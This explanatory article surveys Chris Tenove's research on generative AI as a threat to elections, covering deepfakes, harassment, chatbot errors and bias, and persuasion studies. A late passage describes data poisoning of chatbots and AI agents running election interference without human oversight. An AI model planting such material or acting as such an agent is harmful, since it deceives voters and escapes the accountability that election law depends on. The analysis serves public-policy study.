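# Chris Tenove on generative AI as a threat to elections and democratic deliberation

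## Who is Chris Tenove, and how does he think disinformation harms democracy?

Chris Tenove is a political scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver who studies how digital media affect democratic politics. He is assistant director of the university's Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions (CSDI), which brings academics, students, civil society groups and public officials together to work on democracy in a digital age. Since 2024 he and his colleagues have written about how generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, could affect elections. They argue that it mostly makes existing threats to elections cheaper to carry out, that the risk is manageable, and that exaggerating the risk is also harmful.

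Tenove earned his doctorate at UBC in 2015 and stayed as a postdoctoral fellow. According to *Chris Tenove*, a UBC profile page from the Climate Disinformation and Obstructionism Research Cluster, he works in political theory, political communication and international relations, and at CSDI he oversees projects on platform governance, the rules under which social media companies operate. He has also spent years studying online abuse, including how campaign teams cope with it, violence against women in politics, and strangers' attacks on health communicators during the COVID-19 pandemic. That work helps explain why he counts harassment as well as falsehood among the threats to elections.

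Tenove does most of his research with others, including Spencer McKay and Heidi Tworek. McKay was a doctoral candidate at UBC when he and Tenove first wrote together about election interference, and has since taught political science there and at Capilano University. Tworek, a UBC professor, directs CSDI.

Chris Tenove's view of AI rests on an argument about disinformation and deliberation that he began to build in 2017, well before the current chatbots. Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads with intent to deceive, while misinformation is false material whatever the intent. Political theorists use "deliberation" to mean public discussion in which citizens exchange reasons, treat each other with respect and can all take part. A deepfake is audio, image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A voice clone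 is a deepfake that imitates a speaker, based on samples of speeches and interviews. The Government of Canada (2024) warns that impostors can use voice clones to pose as election staff or to discredit a candidate.

### What an election has to protect

In *Digital Threats to Democratic Elections*, Tenove, Buffie and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research on foreign interference while details of Russian activity in the 2016 US election were still coming out. They used a threat model, a tool from computer security that works through a fixed set of questions: what in the system is worth protecting, what an adversary could do to it, who the adversaries are, where the system is weak, and which counter-measures would help. The first question is fairly easy to answer for a computer network, but answering it for an election takes political theory.

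Tenove and colleagues argue that protecting an election means protecting three functions, not only the result. They adapted this view from the democratic theorist Mark Warren, one of the project's supervisors. People must be able to participate, by voting, running for office or joining the debate, without being threatened for it. Citizens and candidates must have a chance to deliberate. Institutions must be able to act, as an electoral commission does when it enforces spending rules. Foreign actors can damage any of these functions by hacking, spreading misinformation, trolling (threatening and abusing people online), or micro-targeting (using personal data to aim manipulative messages at groups or individuals).

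The 2016 US election involved several techniques. Hackers stole nearly 20,000 emails from the Democratic National Committee, and the emails were leaked shortly before the party's nominating convention, when the leak would hurt most. Most security analysts and US intelligence agencies linked the hackers to Russian intelligence. A social media account called "United Muslims of America", apparently under Russian control, attacked US politicians and spread misinformation about foreign policy.

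The authors found clear evidence that such techniques can undermine participation, with troll networks frequently targeting women and minority groups, and extensive evidence of damage to public deliberation. They wrote that it was not yet clear whether foreign actors had ever flipped an election. In one of their cases, the operation failed. Two days before the final round of France's 2017 presidential election, a large set of documents presented as coming from Emmanuel Macron's campaign appeared online, and bots (automated accounts) promoted it heavily. Most of the engagement with the bots came from foreigners and from French citizens already on the extreme right. News outlets held back, and the electoral commission forbade publication during the legal blackout before the vote.

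This was a synthesis of early research. When the team first searched in May 2017, they found very little peer-reviewed work on the subject, so they relied heavily on working papers and investigative journalism. Its theoretical claim, that interference can do harm without changing who wins, has lasted better than any single finding could, and Tenove built on it in his next major paper.

### From a false post to a damaged system

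In *Protecting Democracy from Disinformation* (2020), Tenove examined how ten democracies and the European Union had responded to disinformation, and what each policy was meant to defend. From more than 100 sources he identified three democratic goods, or things a democracy needs and a threat can damage: self-determination, accountable representation and deliberation. Self-determination is a people's ability to make its own rules free from domination. Citizens get accountable representation from fair elections in which they can choose their representatives and later hold them to account.

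Distinguishing these goods resolves an apparent contradiction. Tenove cites the scholar David Karpf's observation about the political advertisements that Russia-backed actors bought in 2016. Researchers can argue that the purchases were too small to have swung the election, and also that they were a major attack on democratic processes because they violated electoral law. These arguments concern different goods, so evidence for one does not refute the other.

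Deliberation is the hardest of the three to picture as a target. Tenove relies on theorists who treat it as a property of a whole political system, so they don't expect every citizen to weigh evidence like a judge. Parliaments and courts debate close to the point of decision, while citizens talk more loosely among themselves, and the formal bodies should learn from that talk and answer to it. A working system produces reasonably sound information (theorists call this epistemic quality), moral respect between people who disagree, and inclusion of those affected by a decision. Tenove argues that disinformation campaigns can threaten each of these, and takes much of his evidence from Russian activity around the 2016 election.

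The most obvious harm is to the quality of information. Russia-backed actors promoted pseudoscientific conspiracy theories about vaccines and climate change, and also attacked the expert institutions that make high-quality claims about these subjects. The combination matters more than any single falsehood, because people who have given up on these sources have no obvious way to learn that something they believe is untrue. Tenove connects this to a Russian propaganda strategy that analysts named the "firehose of falsehood", which aims in part to make people feel helpless to find out what is accurate or authentic.

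The campaigns attacked moral respect in a different way, by combining false claims with chauvinistic language and imagery. They targeted candidates, officials and social groups that already face obstacles in politics. An image that makes viewers feel revulsion toward a group can make them unwilling to listen to its members, even if it asserts nothing that a fact-checker could correct.

Disinformation harms inclusion through volume, even when each post might be harmless on its own. Bots, fake accounts and paid promotion can flood a forum until real participants can't make themselves heard or come across diverse views. But Tenove notes that digital media have also let some people whom older media marginalized join public discussion.

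Disinformation spreads false claims, but Tenove worries more that these tactics harm the democratic system as a whole by "decreasing people's interest and opportunity to engage in public discussions". Citizens who expect lies, contempt or fake participants have good reason to stay away. When they do, legislators lose part of the discussion from which they should learn what the public wants and why.

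On his view, disinformation can therefore damage deliberation without changing a single vote. Suppose a woman chooses her candidate months before the election and votes as planned. During the campaign, she stops reading news she no longer trusts, comes to see the other side's supporters as not worth arguing with, and leaves a local discussion group that fake accounts have overrun. None of this changes the count, but she has heard and offered fewer reasons. If enough voters go through the same thing, the winner takes office after a contest that did much less to inform anyone or to make the decision legitimate.

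McKay and Tenove devoted a later article, *Disinformation as a Threat to Deliberative Democracy* (*Political Research Quarterly*, 2021), to this good.

The theory identifies ways in which disinformation could do harm, but does not establish how much harm it has done, and Tenove mostly writes "may". Evidence that Russian agents set out to spread contempt is good evidence of a tactic. It is weaker evidence that Americans came to despise each other more as a result, particularly since, as he acknowledges, domestic politicians, journalists and citizens played major roles in spreading disinformation in 2016. The 2018 report had already acknowledged that research lacked strong findings on short-term or long-term harm to democratic institutions and norms. Harm that does not show up in the vote count is also easy to allege and hard to rule out. Tenove's partial answer is that clearer concepts should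 make better measurement possible, because researchers who specify which process they think is at risk, such as trust in the media, the flow of information or the forming of individual preferences, can then study that process.

### Coercion, money and deception

Tenove later moved away from judging whether a campaign is harmful by the content of its messages. *Summary Report* was written for one of the expert panels of Canada's Foreign Interference Commission, a public inquiry into interference in federal elections and democratic institutions. In it, Tenove argues that the usual terms, including misinformation and disinformation, are of limited use to an investigator because they depend on whether a message is false and what its sender intended.

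Both are poor guides in practice. Skilled operators spread authentic posts that suit them as well as false information. They also count on other people to pass their material along, often unwittingly, so the person who posts a message may not intend to deceive anybody. Tenove proposes looking at conduct instead. He defines an information operation as a set of coordinated or complementary actions that includes communication, and calls it "malign" when it involves coercion, financial interference or deception. A foreign actor who contributes to a malign operation is interfering; otherwise, foreigners may legitimately try to influence a debate.

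Coercion is the use of violence, threats or psychological abuse to manipulate behaviour, for instance to drive someone out of politics. Tenove cites a survey in which 43% of US state legislators reported a violent threat during their term or the campaign before it, but he says the full extent of such abuse in Canada, and of foreign involvement in it, is unknown. Financial interference is the illegal or illegitimate use of money to amplify a voice. His example is a US indictment accusing two Russian nationals of covertly directing funds that ended up with influencers in the United States and Canada. Deception means misrepresenting who is communicating or how, as a network of fake accounts does. It also includes deepfakes, and Tenove's example is a cloned voice, linked to Russia-aligned actors, that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election.

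Under this test, an accurate news story can be part of a malign operation if fake accounts push it, while a false story that a citizen posts in good faith is not one. Much of the attraction for Tenove is that governments don't have to judge the truth of enormous numbers of posts. The approach has limits, since foreign actors often stay just within the law, for example by stirring up hostility toward a politician without making a direct threat. Exposure, which may correct a lie, can also spread abuse further.

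### The goods at stake when the tool is AI

By the time generative AI reached election campaigns, then, Tenove and his colleagues had a settled habit of asking which good a given technique puts at risk. In August 2024 McKay, Tenove and colleagues, in *Harmful Hallucinations*, applied it to the new tools. They named these democratic goods:

- elections that are free and fair
- information that citizens can rely on
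- respect between citizens, and room for all of them to take part
- a balance of trust and critical judgment
- effective representation

Most of the list carries over from the earlier work. The least familiar item is the balance of trust and critical judgment. Citizens need enough skepticism to avoid being easily fooled and enough trust to use good information when they get it. Exaggerated warnings about deepfakes can therefore do harm, and McKay and colleagues advise governments and others not to overstate the danger, because the message can itself undermine an election's legitimacy and discourage participation. They also consider how AI might serve these goods, as well as how it might undermine them through deception, pollution of the information environment and harassment.

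Tenove's main statements on AI and elections, nearly all of them joint, are these:

- August 2024: *Harmful Hallucinations*, a CSDI report with McKay and Tenove as lead authors and Tworek among the four co-authors.
- October 2024: an article in Policy Options (2024), a Canadian policy magazine, in which Jenina Ibañez, McKay and Tenove discuss the British Columbia election then under way.
- 26 May 2026: Tenove's testimony on Bill C-25, a bill to amend federal election law, in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs' *Evidence* (2026).
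- Undated: a journal article by Tenove, McKay and Tworek, in *Canadian Policy Responses to Artificial Intelligence–Generated Threats to Democratic Elections*, on which responses are politically feasible in Canada.

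## How does he say generative AI can damage an election?

Tenove and his co-authors sort the harm into deception, harassment and pollution of the information environment. Deception gives voters a false belief about a candidate or about how to vote. Harassment humiliates or frightens people who take part in politics. Pollution fills citizens' sources of information with wrong or worthless material, often without anyone meaning to mislead.

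McKay and colleagues argue that AI mostly makes existing tactics cheaper, citing recent cases from France, India, Slovakia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In Policy Options, Ibañez, McKay and Tenove add that AI speeds up production, but say it is not clear that AI-made material is much more persuasive.

### Cloned voices before a vote

In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received automated phone calls in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, encouraging them to skip the state's presidential primary and wait for the November election. A skilled mimic could have recorded the same message years ago, but voice cloning removes the need for one. The calls threatened free and fair elections because a voter who believed them would have lost a say in the primary.

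The attempt was vulnerable because officials can authoritatively contradict a false claim about voting. In *Protecting elections in the age of generative AI*, a 2024 interview from UBC's public policy school (SPPGA), Tenove noted that the public quickly learned who was responsible, and that charges and fines followed. He contrasted this with Slovakia, where nobody has established who made a fake recording that spread just before the 2023 parliamentary election.

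That recording appeared on 28 September 2023, two days before the vote, as a video two minutes and thirteen seconds long. It showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. On the soundtrack, the two seemed to discuss buying votes in Roma settlements and rewarding Tódová for her help, but the conversation never took place. In another fake from a few days earlier, Šimečka seemed to plan to double the price of beer.

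Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced the video to a hidden account called "Gabika Ha" on the messaging app Telegram but could not trace it further. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, forwarded it from that account to his public Telegram channel at 12:05, about two hours after someone created the file. Some 13,000 users saw it there. It reached a larger audience on Facebook, where the former MP Peter Marček posted it at about three o'clock and drew around 50,000 views. A fact-checker at the news agency AFP counted more than 100,000 views in total, plus 30,000 for a single Instagram post.

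Even if each of those views came from a different person, they would amount to about one Slovak in forty. But nobody could count the people who received the video by chain email or in private groups, and one security analyst estimated that the audience was in the hundreds of thousands.

IPI's *Fake Voices of Europe* reports that Denník N called the video a hoax within an hour of Marček's post, the police issued a warning 43 minutes later, and AFP published a full analysis that night. But Slovak law made these corrections less effective. It prohibits campaigning for 48 hours before an election, and Ondřej Kundra explains in The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) that this kept the media and the government from making specific statements about the recording. The police warned only of "fake videos and recordings", without naming Šimečka.

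Progressive Slovakia led in the exit polls but lost with just under 18% of the vote to almost 23% for Smer, the party of the pro-Russian former prime minister Robert Fico. Journalists began to ask whether a deepfake had swung a national election for the first time. The subtitle of Kundra's article states that it had, although Kundra himself wrote that nobody could definitively gauge its influence.

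De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, find the claim too simple. They point out that many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and refused to talk to them, so the polls probably understated his support from the start. Pro-Kremlin websites had also been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government and more than half believed disinformation about election manipulation, so many people who heard the recording already suspected something like it.

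Tomáš Valášek, the vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, also doubted that the fakes had cost his party votes. He told The Times (*Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?*, 2023) that the party's own analysis showed it had done better among undecided voters in the last days. His view deserves some weight because a defeated party has good reason to blame a forgery. A fact-checker interviewed by the newspaper thought the clips might instead have brought the party's opponents out to vote. Afifi argues for such an effect in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* but describes the analysis as speculative. The clips may have had a small effect on turnout, but no one has measured it. Tenove and colleagues write that AI-enabled content has not yet decisively changed any election outcome.

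On Tenove's account, the video could do damage whoever won. It accused a candidate of rigging the vote in a country where up to 54% of voters already feared fraud, according to a survey that Kőváry Sólymos cites. Anyone who believed it had a reason to distrust the election as well as Šimečka.

No one has been held accountable for the video. On the day it appeared, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of meddling in the election on behalf of Šimečka's party. The Slovak official who investigated the video suspected Russia but could not prove a connection. In January 2024, a prosecutor refused to open a case. Prosecutors were later investigating, and Tódová testified that March, according to Coalition For Women In Journalism's *Slovakia*, which still lists the creator as unknown. Tenove thinks this kind of impunity is closer to the worldwide norm than the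 outcome in New Hampshire is.

McKay and colleagues warn that a deepfake is especially likely to do harm if it presents supposedly private remarks by a candidate or election official and is released immediately before voting day. The Slovak recording closely fits this description. A fake private conversation is harder to disprove than a fake speech, which reporters can check against footage or with people who were there. The only witnesses to a private conversation are the people accused, and voters expect them to deny it. Poor sound also raises less suspicion, because people expect a secret recording to sound bad. Tódová thought the clip was too clumsy for anyone to believe, until friends told her that their university-educated colleagues believed it. When a recording appears two days before the vote, many voters may hear it without ever hearing the correction.

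### Sexualised images and the people they drive away

During the 2024 UK election campaign, an investigation found hundreds of sexually explicit images of women politicians online, made with AI or manipulated by other means. Tenove calls this a global problem. Making such images once took some skill with editing software, but an AI tool needs little more than an ordinary photograph, which every candidate has to publish. The people who make the explicit images don't need a campaign organisation or foreign sponsor.

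Unlike deception, harassment can succeed when no one is fooled. A woman targeted with a fake image already knows it is false, and a correction or an "AI-generated" label does little for her because the image still degrades her in front of colleagues, family and voters. A councillor may then choose not to run again, and another woman who saw what happened may decide never to run. This harms respect and inclusion first, and then representation, because voters lose candidates they might have preferred and never find out.

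The last step, in which women leave politics, is the least documented. Counts of images don't show how many women left, and people give up public life for many reasons. McKay and colleagues still list deepfakes that harass or intimidate candidates as one of the two kinds of content that need attention soonest. The other is false information about how to take part in an election.

Public disapproval offers some protection. Ibañez, McKay and Tenove surveyed 1,005 adults in British Columbia in 2024, and 85.4% said it was unacceptable to create intimate or sexualised deepfakes of a political opponent, while 7.5% found it acceptable. A party caught doing this would probably lose votes, but an anonymous user of an image site doesn't face that risk.

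An attempt to damage an election can also fail because few people see it. In September 2025, CSDI ran two sessions of a tabletop exercise in which academics and practitioners played officials, technology companies, activists and "nefarious influencers" in the invented country of Cascadia. *Stress-Testing AI Threats to Elections*, by Mathews, Sawyer and colleagues, reports how the players rated two scenarios. In one, disparaging deepfakes of candidates, some of them sexualised, had surfaced but had few views. In the other, on the eve of the vote, a streamer urged followers to use AI to make content claiming that ballot-counting machines were defective. Both groups rated the second a bigger threat, partly because of its timing. The scenarios also differed in subject and reach, and only 27 people answered the surveys, so the exercise can't show which difference mattered most. The ratings also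 covered only the threat to the election, not the harm to candidates, who may suffer a good deal from an image that only a few hundred people have seen.

The categories overlap in practice. The fake recording was meant to deceive voters, but it was also another attack on Tódová. Politicians whose corruption she had exposed had already threatened her with criminal charges and sent social workers to check on her children.

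### Mass-produced content and chatbots that get it wrong

Generative AI can pollute the information available to voters through sheer quantity, even if no single fake is convincing. The example in *Policy Options* is from France, where people used AI to make thousands of TikTok videos before the country's election. This makes reliable information harder to find, because citizens have to search through more material to get to something they can use.

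But producing a lot of content does not guarantee a large audience. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024) finds no significant, widespread use of generative AI in that year's European elections. Far-right parties in France, Germany and Italy were among the most consistent users, mostly for campaign materials. The foundation cautions that no one can give an exact figure, because even the platforms struggle to recognise AI-generated content.

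A chatbot misinforms people one at a time, when they have asked a question and are ready to act on the answer. Usually nobody intends the error, so it isn't disinformation, but a voter who turns up on the wrong day still loses their vote. Ibañez, McKay and Tenove noted in 2024 that chatbots had given inaccurate election information in European, British and American campaigns, particularly for voters with disabilities. Fortune (2024) reported that participants in a Columbia University workshop early that year put election questions to five language models and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate.

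Tenove cited two newer tests when he testified on Bill C-25 in May 2026. His opening statement appears in the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *House of Commons Testimony*. One of the tests comes from *Electoral Hallucinations*, by the British think tank Demos, and concerns that spring's Scottish Parliament election. On a single day, the researchers asked each of five services about 75 questions on three real constituencies. The services were ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), Grok and Replika, a companion chatbot.

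Factual errors appeared in 34% of the responses. Some gave the wrong election date or wrong advice about bringing identification, and others contained an invented candidate or, as Local Government Lawyer reported, a made-up expenses scandal. The error rate varied widely between services. In *The New Election Threat*, Robinson gives it as 56% for Replika, 46% for ChatGPT, 22% for Gemini and 9% for Grok. Replika counts as much as ChatGPT in the overall figure, although voters are unlikely to look up a polling date on a companion app. The 34% therefore describes these five services on that day better than what a typical Scottish voter would have read.

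The second test was for bias. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok the policy preferences of 1,500 fictitious voters and asked which three parties suited each voter best. It compared the answers with those of two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' top choice was the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, according to the authority's *AP warns* (2025). For one chatbot the figure was above 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

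The chatbots thus steered voters on the right toward one party and voters on the left toward another, regardless of their more specific preferences. The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reported that the authority did not think anyone had built this in deliberately. Voters would find this fault harder to catch than a wrong election date, which they can look up, because people who ask a chatbot which party to support don't already know the answer. The test used fictitious profiles, so it shows what the chatbots recommended but not whether any real voter followed such advice.

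A newer, larger American test separates kinds of failure that Demos's headline figure combines. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in June 2026. For each of ten states, they wrote fifteen ordinary voter questions and five leading questions built on false or disputed claims. They asked every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses.

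Of the answers to ordinary questions in English, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% were essentially correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. The remaining 12% or so were outdated or wrong. The comparable figure from Demos is 34%, though the services, questions and countries all differ. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. Muse Spark also gave the wrong date for election day twice.

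In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%. This matters for inclusion because Spanish-speaking citizens may also have fewer other sources in their own language. The leading questions caused less trouble, with at most 4% of any model's English answers endorsing a false claim. On this evidence, the models handled well-known conspiracy theories better than the details of postal voting. The researchers warn against reading the results as typical of the whole country, because they asked each question only once and chose states whose rules were changing or in dispute.

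Outright errors may be getting rarer. For *AI and Elections* (2026), States United, an American pro-democracy group, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search. It found factual errors in 7% to 8% of answers in autumn 2025 and in none in early 2026, although the second round covered fewer states. Many of the later answers were still incomplete. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of its responses, and it left declared candidates out of 89% of its lists of people running for governor.

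### Paid answers, poisoned data and AI agents

In his 2026 testimony, Tenove warned of deliberate bias as well as accidental error. He said a company could design a chatbot to favour a side, perhaps because its business model rewards that, and pointed out that OpenAI had begun running advertisements on ChatGPT in some markets. The Dutch test found bias, but Tenove cited no case of advertisers influencing what a chatbot tells voters, which he anticipates will happen.

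The States United study contains a weak hint of commercial pressure. In February 2026, Google's AI search began answering many election questions with bare lists of links instead of written summaries. When the researchers asked the system why, its response mentioned accuracy and making search easier to monetise, but a chatbot's explanation is poor evidence of its owner's motives.

Tenove's second worry is data poisoning, in which someone plants material where an AI model will learn from it and later repeat it to users. A propagandist would no longer have to reach voters directly. De la Fuente and colleagues describe a related weakness, which their institute had already demonstrated, in which hostile actors influence what chatbots say about a topic by filling the gap where reliable information is sparse. That makes the threat plausible for a local race with little news coverage, but Tenove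 presented data poisoning to the committee as a risk and named no election in which it had happened.

He also warned about AI agents, systems that plan and act by themselves. Someone who generates a fake video must still open accounts, post it, answer replies and pay for promotion. An agent could do all of this, coordinating across platforms and raising and spending money. It could serve any of the three harmful uses, and because it can handle money, it could also be used for the financial interference that Tenove had described in his work for the Foreign Interference Commission. Election law depends on finding a person or organisation responsible for a message or donation, which proved impossible in Slovakia even for a single video. Tenove expects responsible users to build in human oversight and malicious ones to leave it out. This part of his account is a forecast, as he gave no example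 of an agent that had interfered in an election.

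## How large is the danger compared with older disinformation?

In August 2024, McKay and colleagues saw generative AI mainly as a cheaper way to carry out old tactics. They judged that it posed more risks than benefits to democratic elections but that the risks were manageable. That October, Ibañez, McKay and Tenove wrote in Policy Options that harmful uses were "unlikely to be catastrophic for election integrity" and that AI-made material was not clearly more persuasive.

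It is easy to see that costs have fallen, but harder to find out whether voters see more fakes as a result and whether those fakes change their minds. A "manageable" danger could also still do harm. The 2024 report described the promises of AI companies, platforms and parties as voluntary commitments that "lack teeth", and called state regulation necessary.

### The missing benefits

McKay and colleagues hoped that AI might inform citizens, support deliberation and improve representation, but found little evidence that it had done any of these well. In his interview with SPPGA, Tenove explained that good political participation is hard to promote with any technology, and that it is harder to help citizens engage with each other than to pump out toxic content online.

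Benefits are also harder to prove than harms. One cloned voice is enough to show misuse, but showing a benefit requires evidence that citizens know more, or have better representatives, than they would without AI. The 2024 comparison was therefore between harms that people had seen and benefits that hardly anyone had measured.

One possible benefit of AI is that it helps campaigns connect with voters. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite an assessment that Indian campaigns used it mostly for this purpose, for instance by translating material in a country with more than 22 languages. Experiments provide firmer evidence of a benefit, because conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that this worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the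 arguments seem to have mattered more than any faith in AI. The experiments show that a chatbot can correct a false belief, but not that chatbots have made any electorate better informed.

### Does alarm do harm?

Tenove argues against exaggerating the danger because doing so could reduce trust. He told SPPGA that people who believe disinformation or deepfakes are widespread are more likely to distrust the whole information system, including the news media, and "maybe even" democratic institutions and election outcomes. He attributed this to research but named no study.

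The link he describes could run in either direction, because someone who already distrusts the news will readily believe that it is full of deepfakes. To show that warnings cause distrust, researchers would have to give warnings to a random half of a group and compare the two halves' trust in news and elections. Simon and Altay, who share Tenove's concern, say only that alarmist talk "could" reduce trust and satisfaction with democracy.

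The argument is plausible given an analysis that Simon and Altay cite. Across studies from 40 countries, with more than 194,000 participants, people were good at spotting false news but too skeptical of true news. If that is the usual mistake, another warning may reduce belief in accurate reports more than it reduces belief in false ones.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports the other finding, from an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Researchers instructed ChatGPT to talk participants out of economic misconceptions while staying truthful. ChatGPT was less persuasive with participants who had first read a warning that its training data leaned toward the opposing party. The warning made people more resistant to accurate information, but the experiment did not test warnings about deepfakes or measure trust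 in elections.

Distrust can also protect people. Repeating a claim usually makes it seem truer, but Simon and Altay cite research in which this effect disappeared when people thought poorly of their information environment. Tenove's advice to be vigilant without becoming fatalistic fits this mixed evidence. However, his claim about trust in election results is the least supported part of his argument.

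### Cheap fakes and scarce attention

Simon and Altay argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. For a false story to affect a vote, someone must produce it, voters must notice it, and it must persuade them. AI makes the first step easier, but it was already easy. A propagandist can put a misleading caption on an old photograph, slow down a video or simply lie. The internet already holds far more low-quality material than anyone will read, and the people who consume most of it tend to seek it out.

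Persuasion is difficult even for well-funded campaigns. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Mass-produced AI posts would have to be more persuasive than these campaigns while competing for the same attention.

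Their review of the 2024 elections supports them. AI-generated content made up about 1% of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in an Indian study, 1.9% of the material that fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh, and about 6% of the American election misinformation that the News Literacy Project collected. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases in the UK election and 11 in the European and French elections combined.

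Such counts miss fakes that nobody recognised, and they depend on what fact-checkers choose to examine. Simon and Altay themselves call for much better data. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

Simon and Altay's argument about attention is weaker when applied to harassment, which can do harm without a large audience. They also accept that AI content could have more effect where little other information circulates.

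The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) lists 102 reported cases in which someone used generative AI to interfere with or influence an election in 2023 or 2024. The cases involved 41 of 151 elections, or 27%. The agency's previous update, in 2023, listed one case. But the agency thought most foreign AI-generated content had likely gained little visibility in democratic societies. For example, Doppelganger, a Russian network that used AI to write articles for imitation news sites, drew only 800,000 views across 700 sites in about ten months, according to German intelligence.

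Foreign operators still depend on the older method of getting somebody popular to repeat their story. In October 2024, a Russian network released a deepfake of a man accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of abusing him at the school where Walz had taught. The accusation attracted significant attention only after influential American commentators covered it.

### What happened in Canada in 2025

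The cyber agency also looked ahead to the next federal election and judged it "very unlikely" that disinformation or cyber activity using AI would do fundamental damage to the integrity of Canadian democracy. It based this forecast on information available up to 27 January 2025. The agency put the chance at roughly 10–30%, although its own scale defines "very unlikely" as 10–24%. These figures come from analysts' judgment rather than a statistical model. Even a 10% chance of such a serious outcome is less reassuring than "very unlikely" sounds.

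A month later, the office of the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who investigates breaches of federal election law, rated AI a "high" risk in an internal note. The office predicted complaints about uses of AI tools that might break the law. Both assessments could be right, since an election can have many offences and still produce a sound result.

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 election-related posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April, a period that included the 28 April vote. They ran each image through a detector they had trained to recognise AI-generated pictures. They then used a second AI model to sort the flagged posts by apparent purpose, and a third to estimate each author's politics from five recent posts.

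The detector flagged 5.86% of the images as "deepfakes", a term the researchers use for any AI-generated picture, including memes, illustrations and art. About half of the flagged images were benign or had nothing to do with politics. The share of images flagged was highest on X, at 7.9%, compared with 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky.

Right-leaning accounts had 9.2% of their images flagged and left-leaning accounts 3.9%. Part of this gap exists because right-leaning accounts were concentrated on X, where synthetic images were more common in general. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%.

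On X, these images drew only 0.5% of the views of the collected posts, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. Realistic fabricated images that could pass for news were rarer but got more views than most other categories of political images. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the main danger comes from a few credible fakes rather than a large number of them.

The detector missed about 22% of the AI-generated images in a test sample and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real ones. If those error rates held across the full dataset, the true share would be about 6.6%, which wouldn't change the conclusion much. A more serious limit is that the study covers only still images on three platforms over six days. It leaves out video, audio, Facebook, TikTok and private messages, so a cloned voice like the one in Slovakia would not appear in it.

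In a survey for The Dais' *Human or AI*, 47% of Canadian residents said they saw deepfakes at least once a week. This doesn't contradict the election study, because the survey wasn't limited to politics or to the same platforms, and people can mistake real footage for fake. But it suggests that many Canadians already think deepfakes are common, which is the belief Tenove worries about.

### Chatbots that change minds

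When McKay and colleagues wrote their report, they had good reason from the research to doubt that AI was unusually persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts found in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) that GPT-4's messages persuaded people, but that tailoring them to each reader brought no significant gain. Argyle, Busby and colleagues likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

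Larger experiments have since found that conversation does make a difference. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to chat with an AI model that argued for one of two candidates. They tested 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians in the week before the 2025 federal election, and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 presidential election.

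In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Waldron says this was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. Waldron reports 1.51 points, while Polskie Radio, citing one of the researchers, reports 2.3. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

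Hause Lin reports in *Governing AI Persuasion* that one in 11 Canadian voters switched to Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, after talking to a chatbot that supported him, and one in 13 switched to Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, after talking to a chatbot that supported him. The conversations lasted six to ten minutes. These were stated intentions, and nobody checked how the participants voted.

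*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Science*, examined why chatbots persuade. The preprint reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after a chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points toward the chatbot's side. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points.

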